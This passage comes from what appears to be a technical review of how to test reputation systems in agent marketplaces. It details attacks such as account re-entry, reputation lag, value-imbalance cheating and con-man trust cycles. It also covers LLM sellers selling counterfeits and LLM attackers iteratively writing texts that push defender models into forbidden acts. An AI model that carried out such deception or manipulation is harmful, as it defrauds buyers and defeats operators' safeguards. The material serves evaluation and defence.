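Shuffling the records helps to separate these effects. The organiser attaches each agent's record to another agent chosen at random, without telling them. The agents still read the same amount of text, with the same mix of praise and complaint, and believe that others will see what they do, but the record they see no longer describes their partner. If normal records produce better results than shuffled ones, the difference comes from the information in them. If shuffled records produce better results than no records, the agents are responding to the presence of records or the belief that someone is watching.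 Sarker and colleagues' negotiation experiment used a similar control, giving agents random or constant trust scores.

Before paying for extra runs, an organiser can check whether reputation reports affect agents' choices by counting how often agents asked for a report and how often they then chose differently from agents without one. In the 2006 ART final, counting the purchases would have been enough.

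### CoopEval: reputation compared with other ways to support cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues compared reputation with three other arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. They used six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximise its own points. The models played the prisoner's dilemma described above and three games with a similar conflict, which involved contributing to a shared fund, undercutting a competitor's price, and investing with a partner who may keep the returns. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in total.

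Under *repetition*, the same players met in every round. Under *reputation*, each player had a new partner every round and saw what that partner had done in the last three rounds. A fuller version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, how their own earlier partners had behaved, and so on. In theory, the extra history helps because punishing a cheat looks the same as cheating unless the player knows what the punished player had done before.

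In the other two arrangements, the players first proposed and voted on a set of rules. Under *mediation*, they could let a third party play for them according to a published plan, such as cooperating only if every player had delegated. Under *contracts*, they could agree on payments that depended on each player's actions.

The scores below average the four games. A score of 0 corresponds to everyone defecting and 1 to everyone cooperating.

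| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Single game, nothing added | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

Reputation was the weakest of the four arrangements. The margins of error on its two versions (0.10 and 0.14) are too wide to conclude that the longer history did harm, but it clearly brought no large benefit.

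The comparison does not show that the records caused the improvement over the single game, because the reputation condition added both multiple rounds and information about partners. The main experiment had no condition in which agents met new partners every round but histories were hidden or shuffled. Such a condition might well have scored close to 0.07, since a selfish agent gains nothing by cooperating if future partners will never learn of it.

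Other results, however, cast doubt on the idea that the models cooperated to protect their future reputation. In additional prisoner's dilemma runs, Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round from 70% to 90%. Cooperation under reputation was lower when the chance was higher, even though agents then had more to lose from a bad record. The models did react to bad records, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. Part of that gap may reflect timing, since partners have no history only in the first round.

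In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde's explanation is that agents received histories but had no shared norm for interpreting them, which is close to what Teacy and colleagues said about ART. The models' written reasoning fits this explanation, because it mentioned uncertainty about other players in 58% of cases under reputation, more than under any other arrangement. Tewolde also warns that the ranking applies only to these implementations. A reputation system that gave each player a clear standing, such as "has cheated without provocation", might do better.

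### RepuNet: removing parts of a reputation system

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the removal check in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems). In their system, RepuNet, each agent describes the other agent's reputation in words after an encounter and scores it from −1 to 1. The agent also assesses its own reputation, decides whether to stay in contact with the other agent, and may gossip about it to a third. The language model does all of this in response to prompts, without a fixed formula.

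The experiments used 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, some with instructions to care about the group and others with instructions to look after themselves. The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, and traded as investors and trustees who could break their agreements. Ren and colleagues ran each scenario five times with the full system and with parts of it removed. These are the cooperation rates over the last five rounds:

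| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip, but no reputation assessments | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Ren and colleagues say cooperation fell below 20% both without reputation and without the whole system. Their figures support this only for agents that had neither reputation nor gossip. With gossip alone, cooperation in the investment scenario was 26%, and results varied greatly between runs, with a spread of 34 percentage points around that figure.

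The assessments clearly made a large difference in this system. Agents without RepuNet also remembered past events, so memory alone does not explain the improvement. But when Ren and colleagues removed gossip, agents could assess others only from their own encounters, and cooperation fell by just two to four points. In the terms used here, those agents had a trust model but no shared reputation. As in ART, nearly all of the benefit came from direct experience.

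Gossip may have added little because it contained few warnings. In the energy-saving scenario, about 90% of the gossip was positive. If agents praise nearly everyone, a listener learns little about whom to avoid. An organiser could detect this early by comparing what agents say about partners that cheated with what they say about partners that did not.

The experiment also does not show how the assessments worked. They may have helped agents identify cheats, or the repeated prompts to think about reputation may have made the agents behave better regardless of what they wrote. Shuffling the assessments would help distinguish these explanations. Agents with RepuNet could also break off contact with partners they distrusted. This can raise the cooperation rate even if no agent changes its behaviour, because cheats are left with fewer partners. Running the same agents with randomly assigned partners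 would show how much of the improvement remains without partner choice.

### Magentic Marketplace: a large market without a reputation system

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger setting, with up to 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. A customer agent searches for a restaurant or contractor, exchanges messages with the businesses it selects, receives offers and pays for one. The customer gains the value of the order minus its price, and the order has value only if it includes every item and feature the customer asked for.

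This market has the large population that ART lacked, but Bansal and colleagues did not test reputation in it. Their agents did not learn from earlier purchases, and the market had no review or rating system, although the software lets researchers add one. Some businesses put invented reviews and customer numbers in their own descriptions, as one of several attempts at manipulation. These attempts barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, while smaller models such as GPT-OSS-20B paid more to businesses that made such claims. The experiment measured how easily unsupported claims sway an agent. It had no honest reviews for comparison, so it can't show whether an agent uses real ones well.

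The market would also need to change how it delivers offers before a rating system could show its value. In tests of offer order, the models took the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time. An agent that buys from the first business to reply will not compare ratings, so reputation would appear useless even if the rating system worked well. Delivering all the offers together, in random order, would remove the advantage of a fast reply.

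A long list of sellers does not guarantee a wide choice, because agents can ignore most of it. In tests by Bansal and colleagues, most models contacted only a few businesses however many the search returned. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may search better, but an organiser should still record how many sellers each agent seriously considered. An agent that looks at only three of 300 sellers has no reason to consult a reputation system about the rest.

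## Cheaters who plan: what simple opponents failed to reveal

A market in which reputation matters still needs agents that cheat, and the organiser has to decide how they do it. The simplest cheater decides at random before each deal whether to cheat. Many designers tested their trust models against such agents, or against agents that always behave in the same way, and reported good results. *Strategic cheaters* instead choose when to be honest and when to cheat so as to profit despite the reputation system. In 2009 Kerr and Cohen tested five systems against cheaters of this kind, and all five failed.

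### Why random cheating is an easy test

An agent that cheats at random in half of its deals soon has a record that matches its behaviour. After ten honest deals and ten dishonest ones, its beta score is 11/22, or 0.5, while a seller with 20 honest deals scores 21/22, or about 0.95. A buyer that picks the seller with the highest score will then avoid the cheater.

The beta formula also assumes that an agent has a fixed rate of honesty. Muller, Liu and colleagues explain in *On Robustness of Trust Systems* that the beta model gives mathematically correct probabilities provided that users behave as the designer assumed. Coin-tossing cheaters meet that condition. They ignore the size of an order, how long complaints take to arrive and their own score, so a test against them can't show what happens when a seller takes these into account.

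In *Resistance of Trust Management Systems Against Malicious Collectives*, Novotný and Zavoral found that researchers on peer-to-peer networks, like those studying marketplaces, usually tested trust systems only against simple strategies. When Novotný and Zavoral tried more sophisticated strategies on five systems, most of the traditional designs were vulnerable.

### Kerr and Cohen's marketplace

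The simulated market had 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 sellers that cheated at random half of the time and 250 strategic cheaters. Each day a buyer needed up to five products from a range of 1,000, most of them cheap. All sellers charged the same price for a given product, and an honest seller kept 25% of it as profit. A cheating seller shipped nothing and kept the whole price, and the buyer found out 14 days later. Each simulation ran for 1,000 days, and Kerr and Cohen compared profits over the second half, when sales had settled.

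They made conditions easy for the reputation systems. Every buyer received every other buyer's reports, and all the reports were honest. The cheaters could only make offers, deliver or fail to deliver, and open new accounts for free.

Four of the systems were Tran and Cohen's model, the beta system, TRAVOS and Yu and Singh's model. The fifth was Kerr and Cohen's own Basic Trunits, in which a seller must put up "trust units" in proportion to the value of each sale. The market operator holds the units until the buyer reports. An honest seller gets them back plus a few more, a cheat loses them, and a seller with too few units can't sell.

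Honesty is more profitable only if the system cuts cheaters' sales far enough. An honest seller earns 25 cents per dollar of sales. A random cheater keeps the full dollar half the time and 25 cents the other half, which averages 62.5 cents, or 2.5 times the honest margin. The system therefore has to hold random cheaters below 40% of honest sellers' sales. For a cheater that never delivers, the limit is 25%.

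The strategic cheaters used three main plans:

- In the *re-entry* attack, a seller opens an account, takes money for a time without shipping anything, then drops the account and opens another. Other researchers call this whitewashing.
- In the *reputation lag* attack, a seller is honest for 45 days, cheats for 15 and then abandons the account, just as the complaints begin to arrive.
- In the *value imbalance* attack, a seller delivers small orders and cheats on large ones, keeping enough honest sales on its record to look reliable.

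In another test, each cheater ran all three at once through separate accounts. The table gives a cheater's average profit as a percentage of an honest seller's, so a figure above 100 means cheaters earned more.

| System | Random cheating | Reputation lag | Value imbalance | Re-entry | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 121.9 | 138.7 | 146.3 | 5,573.4 | 6,765.1 |
| Beta | 62.9 | 59.2 | 126.2 | 229.0 | 288.3 |
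| TRAVOS | 57.6 | 73.8 | 225.1 | 310.0 | 613.0 |
| Yu and Singh | 82.4 | 269.7 | 199.9 | 263.4 | 723.4 |
| Basic Trunits | 0.0 | 101.2 | 35.3 | 291.7 | 577.7 |

Against random cheaters, four of the five systems made honesty more profitable than cheating. Tran and Cohen's model failed because its buyers learn only from their own purchases, and sellers kept leaving and joining. Cheaters who re-entered the market defeated all five systems. Under the beta system, their sales reached 57.2% of honest sellers' sales, more than twice the 25% limit.

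They managed this partly by flooding the market. A seller that never ships can advertise even goods it has no means of supplying. Suppose one cheater makes nine of the ten offers for a product, all from unknown accounts. A buyer then has only a 10% chance of finding the honest seller. If it is cheated, it learns nothing useful, because the cheater will soon discard the account.

Flooding is profitable even for sellers that deliver every order. In what Kerr and Cohen call *proliferation*, a seller offers the same goods through many accounts, so buyers choosing at random between equally rated sellers pick it more often. A test that counts only broken promises would not detect this attack. The seller's profits ranged from 307% of an ordinary honest seller's under the beta system to 521% under Basic Trunits.

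The combined attack also works when the cheater doesn't know which of these systems it faces, because accounts whose plan fails attract no buyers and cost nothing to keep, while the others make money. The systems therefore can't be defended on the grounds that a cheater wouldn't know which one was in use.

### The value-imbalance attack by hand

The beta system counts deals and ignores their size. Suppose a seller makes 20 sales at $10 and one at $200, all at the 25% margin. If it delivers everything, it earns 25% of $400, or $100. If it cheats on the $200 order, it earns $50 on the small ones and keeps the $200, for a total of $250.

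A seller that delivers 20 orders and then cheats on a large one has a beta score of (20 + 1) / (21 + 2), or about 0.91. Delivering the large order would have raised the score only to 22/23, or about 0.96. A buyer that always picks the highest score would prefer an honest seller with an equally long record, but it would choose the cheat over a newer honest seller with eight deals and no complaints, whose score is only 0.90.

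Counting dollars instead of deals would close this gap. The seller honoured $200 of its $400 in orders, so its score would be 201/402, or 0.5, the same as a newcomer's. Under Basic Trunits, which ties each penalty to the value of the sale, value-imbalance cheaters earned only 35.3% as much as honest sellers.

The measured advantage over the beta system was 26%, much smaller than in this example. Judging by the cheaters' sales and profits, only about a fifth of their revenue came from cheated orders, compared with half in the example. Kerr and Cohen chose the attack's settings arbitrarily and did not tune them. TRAVOS did worse than the beta system, apparently because a buyer with enough experience of a seller stops asking others about it, and so misses their warnings after a run of good small purchases.

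### Why a failed attack proves little

The reputation lag attack earned less against the beta system than coin-tossing did. It worked the first time, but by the time the cheaters returned under new names, buyers had already found sellers they trusted. Taken alone, that column might suggest that the beta system copes well with delayed feedback.

Sirur and Muller, in *The Reputation Lag Attack* (2019), dispute this. They argue that the re-entry attack was in effect a lag attack without the honest phase, since its profits also depended on selling before buyers learned of the cheating. On that reading, the delay that seemed harmless when the lag attack earned 59.2% also let cheaters earn 229.0% through re-entry. Sirur and Muller also object that news in Kerr and Cohen's market reached everyone at once after the 14-day delay. In many real networks it spreads from one user to the next, which gives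 a cheater more time.

They proved the attacker's best order of actions in networks of that kind when users give old and new deals equal weight. The attacker should first behave well, then wait for its good reputation to spread (which Kerr and Cohen's cheaters never did), and then cheat as often as it can until users refuse to deal.

The order of an attacker's actions matters a great deal. *The Reputation Lag Attack*, Sirur's 2022 summary of a thesis with the same title, describes simulations in which attackers mixed honest deals and pauses into their cheating at random. The honest deals gave them no unfair advantage, and the pauses hurt them because reports of their cheating spread during them. Attackers that took the same actions in the proven order outperformed every strategy tried before. An organiser who tested only the random attackers would have passed a vulnerable system.

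Kerr and Cohen note that a successful attack shows that a weakness exists, while a failed one shows only that this version of the attack did not exploit it. Several features of their experiment limit what its numerical results can show beyond that.

They report one example run per system. They say that results were very consistent between runs but give no measure of the spread, so a gap as small as the one between 59.2 and 62.9 should not be taken as evidence of a real difference.

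Cheaters made up two thirds of the sellers. Kerr and Cohen defend this proportion by arguing that successful cheating attracts more cheaters, and that protection against cheating shouldn't collapse when there is a lot of it. This is a fair defence of the claim that the weaknesses exist, but an organiser can't tell from it how much a few cheaters could earn in a mostly honest market. Kerr and Cohen left other proportions of cheaters to later work.

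New accounts were free, and every attack in the experiment except value imbalance relied on them. A registration fee or a deposit could make re-entry unprofitable. Value imbalance needs only one account, so it is the attack most likely to still work in a market that checks identities.

The cheaters also followed fixed scripts. An attacker run by a language model might watch its sales and adjust, so it could earn more than the profits in the table.

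### Cheating in cycles

A cheater can profit by repeatedly rebuilding trust, without large orders or new accounts. In *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* (2010), Salehi-Abari and White analysed a "con-man" agent that is honest until its victim's trust reaches a chosen level, cheats once, then rebuilds the trust and cheats again. They proved that this cycle can continue indefinitely against Yu and Singh's model, Regret and FIRE (which both give recent deals more weight), and probabilistic models such as the beta system and TRAVOS.

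For the beta system the proof is short. If *T* is the chosen level of trust, the number of honest deals needed to make up for one cheat is

honest deals = T / (1 − T)

To hold its score at a trust level of 0.8, a cheater needs four honest deals for every dishonest one. It needs nine at 0.9 and 19 at 0.95, however long its record is. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven honest deals and one dishonest one give a score of 0.8. Four more honest deals and one more cheat bring the totals to eleven and two, and the score to 12/15, which is again 0.8. Another such round gives 16/20. The score can stay at 0.8 indefinitely because it is close to the share of honest deals, and each round is four-fifths honest.

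Yu and Singh's model works differently but has the same weakness. Its trust values have a maximum of 1. When trust is high, each honest deal shrinks the gap between an agent's trust value and 1 by a fixed fraction, and each cheat widens it by a fixed factor. With one of the settings that Salehi-Abari and White tried, an honest deal shrinks the gap by 10% and a cheat makes it 1.25 times as wide. Three honest deals after a cheat shrink the gap to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, of its widened size, which more than repairs the damage. The con man can therefore make up for each cheat with three honest deals, however often it has cheated before. It has to know the model's settings to calculate this number, as it does with FIRE but not with the beta system or Regret.

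How much harm a cheater does depends on the score buyers require. An agent that is honest in four deals out of five arguably deserves a score of 0.8, which misleads only buyers that treat 0.8 as safe. With equal prices and Kerr and Cohen's 25% margin, a seller that cheats on every fifth order earns 60% more than an honest one with the same sales. If buyers insist on 0.95, so the seller can cheat on only one order in twenty, the advantage falls to 15%. The theorems also cover only a single victim with no other sellers to choose from. They show that a con man can always win back its trust score, but not that it would keep its customers in a competitive market.

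Salehi-Abari and White's own model, AER, resists the cycle by changing its settings after every cheat, so that later honest deals earn less trust and later cheats lose more. Starting from the settings above, with AER's adjustment rate at 0.1, the con man needs about 4 honest deals to recover from its first cheat, then 8, 15 and 30 for the next three. *A Mathematical Analysis of Computational Trust Models* gives full proofs that this number keeps rising but always stays finite, so AER never shuts an agent out permanently.

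Under these strict rules, an honest agent whose deliveries sometimes fail by accident would face the same growing penalties as a con man. AER also attaches the penalties to an identity, so a con man that can open a new account starts again on the original, lenient terms.

### When the raters are dishonest

In all of these attacks the seller cheats and the reports about it are true. Raters can lie too, either to promote a seller or to damage its rivals. Among rating attacks that change over time, researchers have paid most attention to *camouflage*, in which a rater reports honestly until others trust it and then begins to lie. Wang, Muller and colleagues (2016), in *Is It Harmful When Advisors Only Pretend to Be Honest?*, concluded that camouflage attacks are "far from the most harmful". Their result does not cover sellers that build up a good reputation before cheating.

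They measured harm by how much a user could still learn from a rating about what the rater observed. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose half of the raters are attackers, each rater gives two ratings, and the user can check the first before receiving the second. Two honest ratings would give the user two bits.

If the attackers use camouflage, they tell the truth in the first rating and lie in the second. The user can rely fully on the first rating but learns nothing from the second, because it can't tell the attackers from the honest raters, so it gets one bit of information in total. If the attackers always lie, the user learns nothing from the first rating until it checks it, but checking exposes the attackers, so the user can reverse their second rating and again gets one bit.

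Under Wang and colleagues' formula, the worst attackers are equally likely to tell the truth and then lie, lie and then tell the truth, or lie twice. The user then gets only about 0.2 bits of information. The first rating is nearly useless, and checking it does little to help the user decide whom to believe next. In every case Wang and colleagues studied, the most harmful attackers were more likely to lie than to tell the truth from their first rating.

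The calculation assumes a user that extracts everything the ratings contain, which requires knowing how many attackers there are and how they behave. Real trust models lack this information. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested four of these models in *Robustness of Trust Models and Combinations for Handling Unfair Ratings*, using a market of 20 buyers and 50 runs for each attack. They scored the models on how often honest buyers chose the honest one of two large sellers, from −1 (never) to 1 (always).

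The attackers made up 6 of the 20 buyers in half of the tests and 14 in the other half. Zhang and colleagues call the cases with a dishonest majority *Sybil attacks*, although the term usually means one party controlling many identities.

| Trust model | Minority, always lying | Minority, camouflage | Minority, new account daily | Majority, always lying | Majority, camouflage | Majority, new account daily |
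|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, with a filter for unusual ratings | 0.84 | 0.87 | −0.48 | −0.98 | −0.63 | −0.60 |
| iCLUB | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.95 | −0.16 |
| TRAVOS | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| Personalized | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.67 | −1.00 |

(Scores can slightly exceed 1 because the number of purchases from the two sellers varied by chance.)

Camouflage did little damage when a minority used it, which fits Wang and colleagues' conclusion. When a majority used it, TRAVOS went from fairly reliable (0.66) to harmful (−0.60). TRAVOS assumes that a rater's behaviour stays the same, so it already rated the attackers as trustworthy when they started lying. An organiser should therefore keep camouflage in the test, because its harm depends on the trust model and the number of attackers, even if it would do little harm to an ideal user.

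When attackers were in the majority and used fresh accounts, they defeated all four models. Zhang and colleagues then combined the models in pairs, first removing the raters that one model distrusted and then applying another model's filter to the rest. Three of the four pairs built this way scored at least 0.87 against all six attacks. But they designed the pairs after studying these attacks and tested them on the same six, so the scores do not show how the pairs would handle a new one. The six attacks did not include the mixture of truth and lies that Wang and colleagues later identified as the most harmful.

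### Which attacks to run and which result to report

Muller and colleagues argue that testers should not limit an attacker to attacks the testers have thought of. They compare the best result an attacker could achieve with any strategy to the best an ordinary user could achieve. No simulation can try every strategy, but an organiser can adopt part of the idea by reporting the most profitable attack found rather than the average. Under the beta system, a cheater would choose re-entry, which earned 229% of honest sellers' profits. The average across random cheating, reputation lag and value imbalance was 83%, which would look reassuring if reported alone.

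The organiser should also vary the conditions on which an attack depends. Running re-entry with free accounts and again with a deposit shows how large the deposit has to be. Running each attack with 5% cheaters and again with a majority shows whether the system fails only when cheaters outnumber honest agents. The test with free accounts is especially important for language-model agents because their identities are easy to copy. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), language-model sellers not instructed to cheat showed an intent to exploit re-entry at a rate of 63.4%, compared with 23.2% for value imbalance and 16.2% for reputation lag.

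Organisers who change a system to block one attack should rerun the others. Sirur suggests giving old good deeds less weight, so that an attacker can't build a good reputation and exploit it later. Muller and colleagues warn that a system that forgets is especially vulnerable to an agent that cheats, waits until the cheating is forgotten and then rebuilds its score. Giving old behaviour less weight may therefore help against the first attacker but hurt against the second, and an organiser who tests only the first could mistake the change for an overall improvement.

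## Letting language models play the attacker

Kerr and Cohen's cheaters followed scripts, so their experiment couldn't show what a cheater would try after a script had failed. An *adaptive adversary* changes its method after seeing how the system under test responds. A language model can do this because it can read the result of one attempt and plan the next. But if a language model tries to cheat and fails, the result means little unless the organiser also states the model's goal, the information it had and how many attempts it could make.

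### Scripted, searched and live attacks

An organiser can produce attacks in three ways. First, a person can write a script, which takes few resources and is exactly repeatable but covers only what its author thought of. Second, a program can generate many candidate attacks, try them on a copy of the system and keep the best. This search can find combinations nobody expected, but only among moves that someone has listed in advance, such as "up to ten false ratings". Third, a live attacker can choose each step during the test in response to what has happened so far. A language model playing this attacker can also write messages, make promises and invent excuses. Live attacks take the most resources and vary from run to run.

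### Specifying the adversary

For any of these, the organiser should settle five things before the first attack. The examples below are for a marketplace where buyers rely on the beta score.

| Decision | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A result that a program can check | Earn more than an honest seller, after paying for the attack |
| Knowledge | The rules, formulas and records the attacker can see | The score's formula and all public ratings, but no buyer's private records |
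| Budget | How many identities, false reports and attempts it may use, and the price of each | Up to ten accounts at $5 each, and 15 practice markets |
| Feedback | What it learns after each attempt | Its own sales, ratings and profit |
| Stopping rule | When the attempts end, and which of them count | After the practice markets it picks one plan, which then runs in 30 new markets |

The last row uses new markets because the best of 15 attempts is partly luck. The attacker's highest profit from the practice markets would overstate what it could earn by using the same plan again. When one success does all the damage, as when an agent reveals a password, the organiser should instead count any success within the allowed attempts.

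### Searching for attacks on a trust model

In *Identifying Vulnerabilities in Trust and Reputation Systems*, Güneş, Tran-Thanh and Norman searched for attacks instead of scripting them. Their attacker is one of 20 service providers and wants to rise in a customer's ranking. It controls two of the 20 witnesses who report to that customer, and it can add a fixed number of false reports. Each controlled witness can praise or criticise one provider, which gives 40 options per witness. With ten false reports and a given pair of witnesses, there are 9 ways to split the reports and 40 × 40 combinations of options, or 14,400 possible attacks. The program tried a random 1% of the possible attacks, calculated the ranking after each and kept the best attack.

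In a smaller example of what such a search can find, the attacker starts in third place with a trust value of 0.62, behind rivals with 0.63 and 0.72, and can make five false reports. It uses one to praise itself, one to criticise the rival in second place and three to criticise the leader. Its own trust value rises only to 0.63, but its rivals fall to 0.59 and 0.62, so it comes first. An organiser who had defined the goal as a higher trust value would have recorded a gain of 0.01 and probably dismissed the attack.

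The search ran from 3,000 starting situations against each of five systems: the beta system, TRAVOS, EigenTrust, a statistical model called HABIT and a plain average of all reports. The attacker gained at least two places on average against each system, and EigenTrust and TRAVOS were the most vulnerable. The most effective attacks on every system combined reports about the attacker with reports about its rivals. Several models designed to cope with false reports did worse than the plain average, which is a good reason to include a very simple system in any such test.

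The attacker in this study knows which trust model it faces and sees all the evidence. Güneş and colleagues defend this as the worst case a designer should plan for. They also let the attacker use any witness for free, although a trusted witness would presumably cost more to bribe. The attacker attacks only once, so it never has to respond to a countermeasure.

A search like this needs a system that can run thousands of times and an attack made of parts that can be listed. Both requirements are easy to meet when the trust model is a formula, but much harder when the buyer is a language model reading written reviews, because each trial is slow and nobody can list every review an attacker might write.

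### Sellers that are free to cheat

Testers can give language models a profit motive and see whether they cheat. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* describes one such test, TruthMarketTwin, with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Each market lasted ten rounds, and each condition had five runs.

A high-quality item cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller could advertise a low-quality item as high-quality and make $6 on it, compared with $4 on a real high-quality item. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and could then rate the seller. In some of the markets, sellers could also back a high-quality claim with an $8 stake. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1, and a seller whose claim was false lost the stake, which turned the $6 profit into a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a share *p*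 of false claims, a seller who backs false claims with a stake earns an average of 6 − 8*p* dollars per item, which is less than the $4 from honest selling when *p* is more than a quarter.

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Counterfeits sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

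Counterfeits fell from about 13% of sales to 3%, although the number varied a lot between runs (the standard deviations were 21.5 and 9.4).

These results reflect GPT-4o's behavior more than the effect of the guarantees. Buyers had enough money to buy every item, so bad ratings never reduced a seller's sales. A seller could have spent its $18 budget on nine low-quality items each round, advertised them all as high-quality and earned $54, compared with $16 for four honest high-quality items. If all ten sellers had done so, they would have made $5,400 per run instead of $1,234. They had some reason for caution, because their instructions warned that goods might not sell and that a better rating might attract buyers. The guarantee was also optional, so a seller intent on cheating could have sold counterfeits without one and kept the full $6 for each.

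The rates given earlier for these sellers' intent to exploit re-entry and value imbalance are even weaker evidence. They come from interview questions with two possible answers. For re-entry, the seller had to imagine that it already had many bad reviews for fraud and say whether it would start again with a clean record. The value-imbalance question was about cutting prices to gain a reputation, even though the market fixed all prices. An organiser shouldn't use these rates to decide which attacks to test.

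Another set of runs let sellers exchange messages, starting with a piece of bad news. With guarantees available, sellers sold no counterfeits after news of higher platform fees and an average of 1.0 after news of an urgent debt. After news of a price war they sold 8.0, close to the 9.8 they sold with ratings alone. In all the runs with messages and ratings alone, the average was below 10, compared with 45.8 in the original runs without messages. The ability to exchange messages, or the content of those messages, seems to have reduced cheating more than the guarantees did. A run with a neutral opening message would have helped to separate these two effects.

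An organiser who wants to know how much a system can withstand therefore needs an attacker with instructions to attack.

### Attackers that learn from each attempt

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) gave language models such instructions. In each of their 21 scenarios, a defending model has a task, and the attacker writes one of the texts the defender reads. In one scenario, the defender decides which papers a conference accepts, and the attacker writes an author's reply to the reviewers. A program checks whether the defender did something forbidden, such as accepting a paper whose scores were too low. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees its earlier attempts, the defender's answers and feedback from the checking program. The defender starts every round with no memory of the previous ones.

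Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. Each of the nine pairings had five battles per scenario, for a total of 945.

| Rounds allowed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battles won by the attacker | 0.3% | 3.7% | 5.1% | 9.0% | 11.4% |

A test with a single attempt would have found almost nothing, and the success rate was still rising when the battles ended.

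The attackers needed feedback as well as extra attempts. In three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues ran attackers that had 15 attempts but could not see their earlier attempts or the defender's replies. Those attackers won none of 36 battles, while attackers with the full history won 13 of 36. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful, because the forbidden act was to approve faulty code and the program counted approvals of a version the attacker had repaired. The difference remains clear without them, but an organiser should read a sample of the winning attacks to check that the program is testing for the intended goal.

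The choice of attacker mattered too. Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as attacker, Gemini 38 and GPT-5.4 17. Testing a defender only against GPT-5.4 would have made it look about three times as secure as testing it only against Opus. Models sometimes refuse to write an attack, so some of this gap may reflect willingness rather than skill. Newer models have overtaken all three, so these figures are out of date, but the reasons for using several attackers and recording their refusals still hold.

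In a separate experiment with Opus as the attacker, giving the defender a memory of earlier rounds reduced the attacker's success rate from 57% to 31%. In a marketplace, a seller that returns to the same buyer faces a defender with such a memory, but one that keeps finding new buyers does not, so the organiser should test both cases.

None of the 21 scenarios includes a reputation system, so they can't show how well one would resist these attackers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covered 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, such as a seller earning trust before cheating.

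### How cheap an attack can be

An attacker with unlimited money and identities could probably defeat most reputation systems, so the resources a successful attack requires matter as much as whether one exists. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) reports a successful attack that requires a single task.

They studied systems that keep a separate trust score for each of an agent's skills. An agent may have few results for a particular skill, so the system borrows evidence from related ones. With two skills, using a phone app and taking notes, the score for phone tasks is

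score = (phone successes + *b* × note successes) / (phone tasks + *b* × note tasks)

where *b* sets how much a note task counts as evidence about phone tasks. At the recommended value of 0.1, ten note tasks count as much as one phone task. An agent that succeeded in 2 of 4 phone tasks and 18 of 20 note tasks would score (2 + 1.8) / (4 + 2), or 0.63.

Xia and Wang applied this to the recorded results of 14 agents on AppWorld, a public benchmark of tasks in everyday apps. Agents that did well on note tasks also tended to do well on phone tasks (the correlation was 0.86), so the borrowing seemed justified. They then added an imaginary attacker with a perfect record on notes and no ability at all with phones. Because it has never attempted a phone task, its score is

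score = (*b* × note successes) / (*b* × note tasks) = 1

The *b* cancels, and the number of note tasks no longer matters. One success gives the attacker a perfect phone score, and the system sends it the phone tasks. Xia and Wang measured the damage as *regret*, the difference in true ability between the best available agent and the one the system chose. Regret rose from 0 to 0.94, where 1 is the worst possible result.

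The algebra also shows why the obvious defences fail. Limiting how many note tasks an agent may do is useless if one is enough for the attack, and lowering *b* changes nothing unless it reaches zero. Setting *b* to match the measured correlation between skills doesn't help, because these two skills are related. Xia and Wang could detect the attackers perfectly, but detection has no effect unless the system acts on it.

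One defence did bring regret back to 0. It stops the system borrowing evidence for any agent with no results in the skill itself. An attacker can get past this gate by attempting one phone task and failing it. Its score is then 0.1*n* / (1 + 0.1*n*), where *n* is its number of successful note tasks. With 64 successes the score is 6.4/7.4, or 0.86, which was enough to capture the phone tasks again. Xia and Wang point out that 64 note tasks were not enough for an attacker with two or more failures, but an attacker has no reason to fail more than once.

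The gate therefore raises the number of tasks needed for the attack from one to about 65. If a note task costs five cents, the attack costs $3.25, which is a serious obstacle if phone jobs pay a few cents but almost none if they pay $100. The gate also prevents honest newcomers from getting credit for related work until they have completed their first phone task.

Part of the problem is that the formula has no starting assumption about new agents. Adding the beta score's two imaginary deals would give an agent a phone score of (0.1 + 1) / (0.1 + 2), or 0.52, after one successful note task, so the attacker would again need many tasks to look excellent. Xia and Wang did not test this version.

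They found the attack by working through the formula, without running a language model. An attacker that saw only its own sales might need many attempts to find the same weakness. This is a practical reason to show the formula to a language-model attacker, at least in some runs.

### When a reputation is worth giving up

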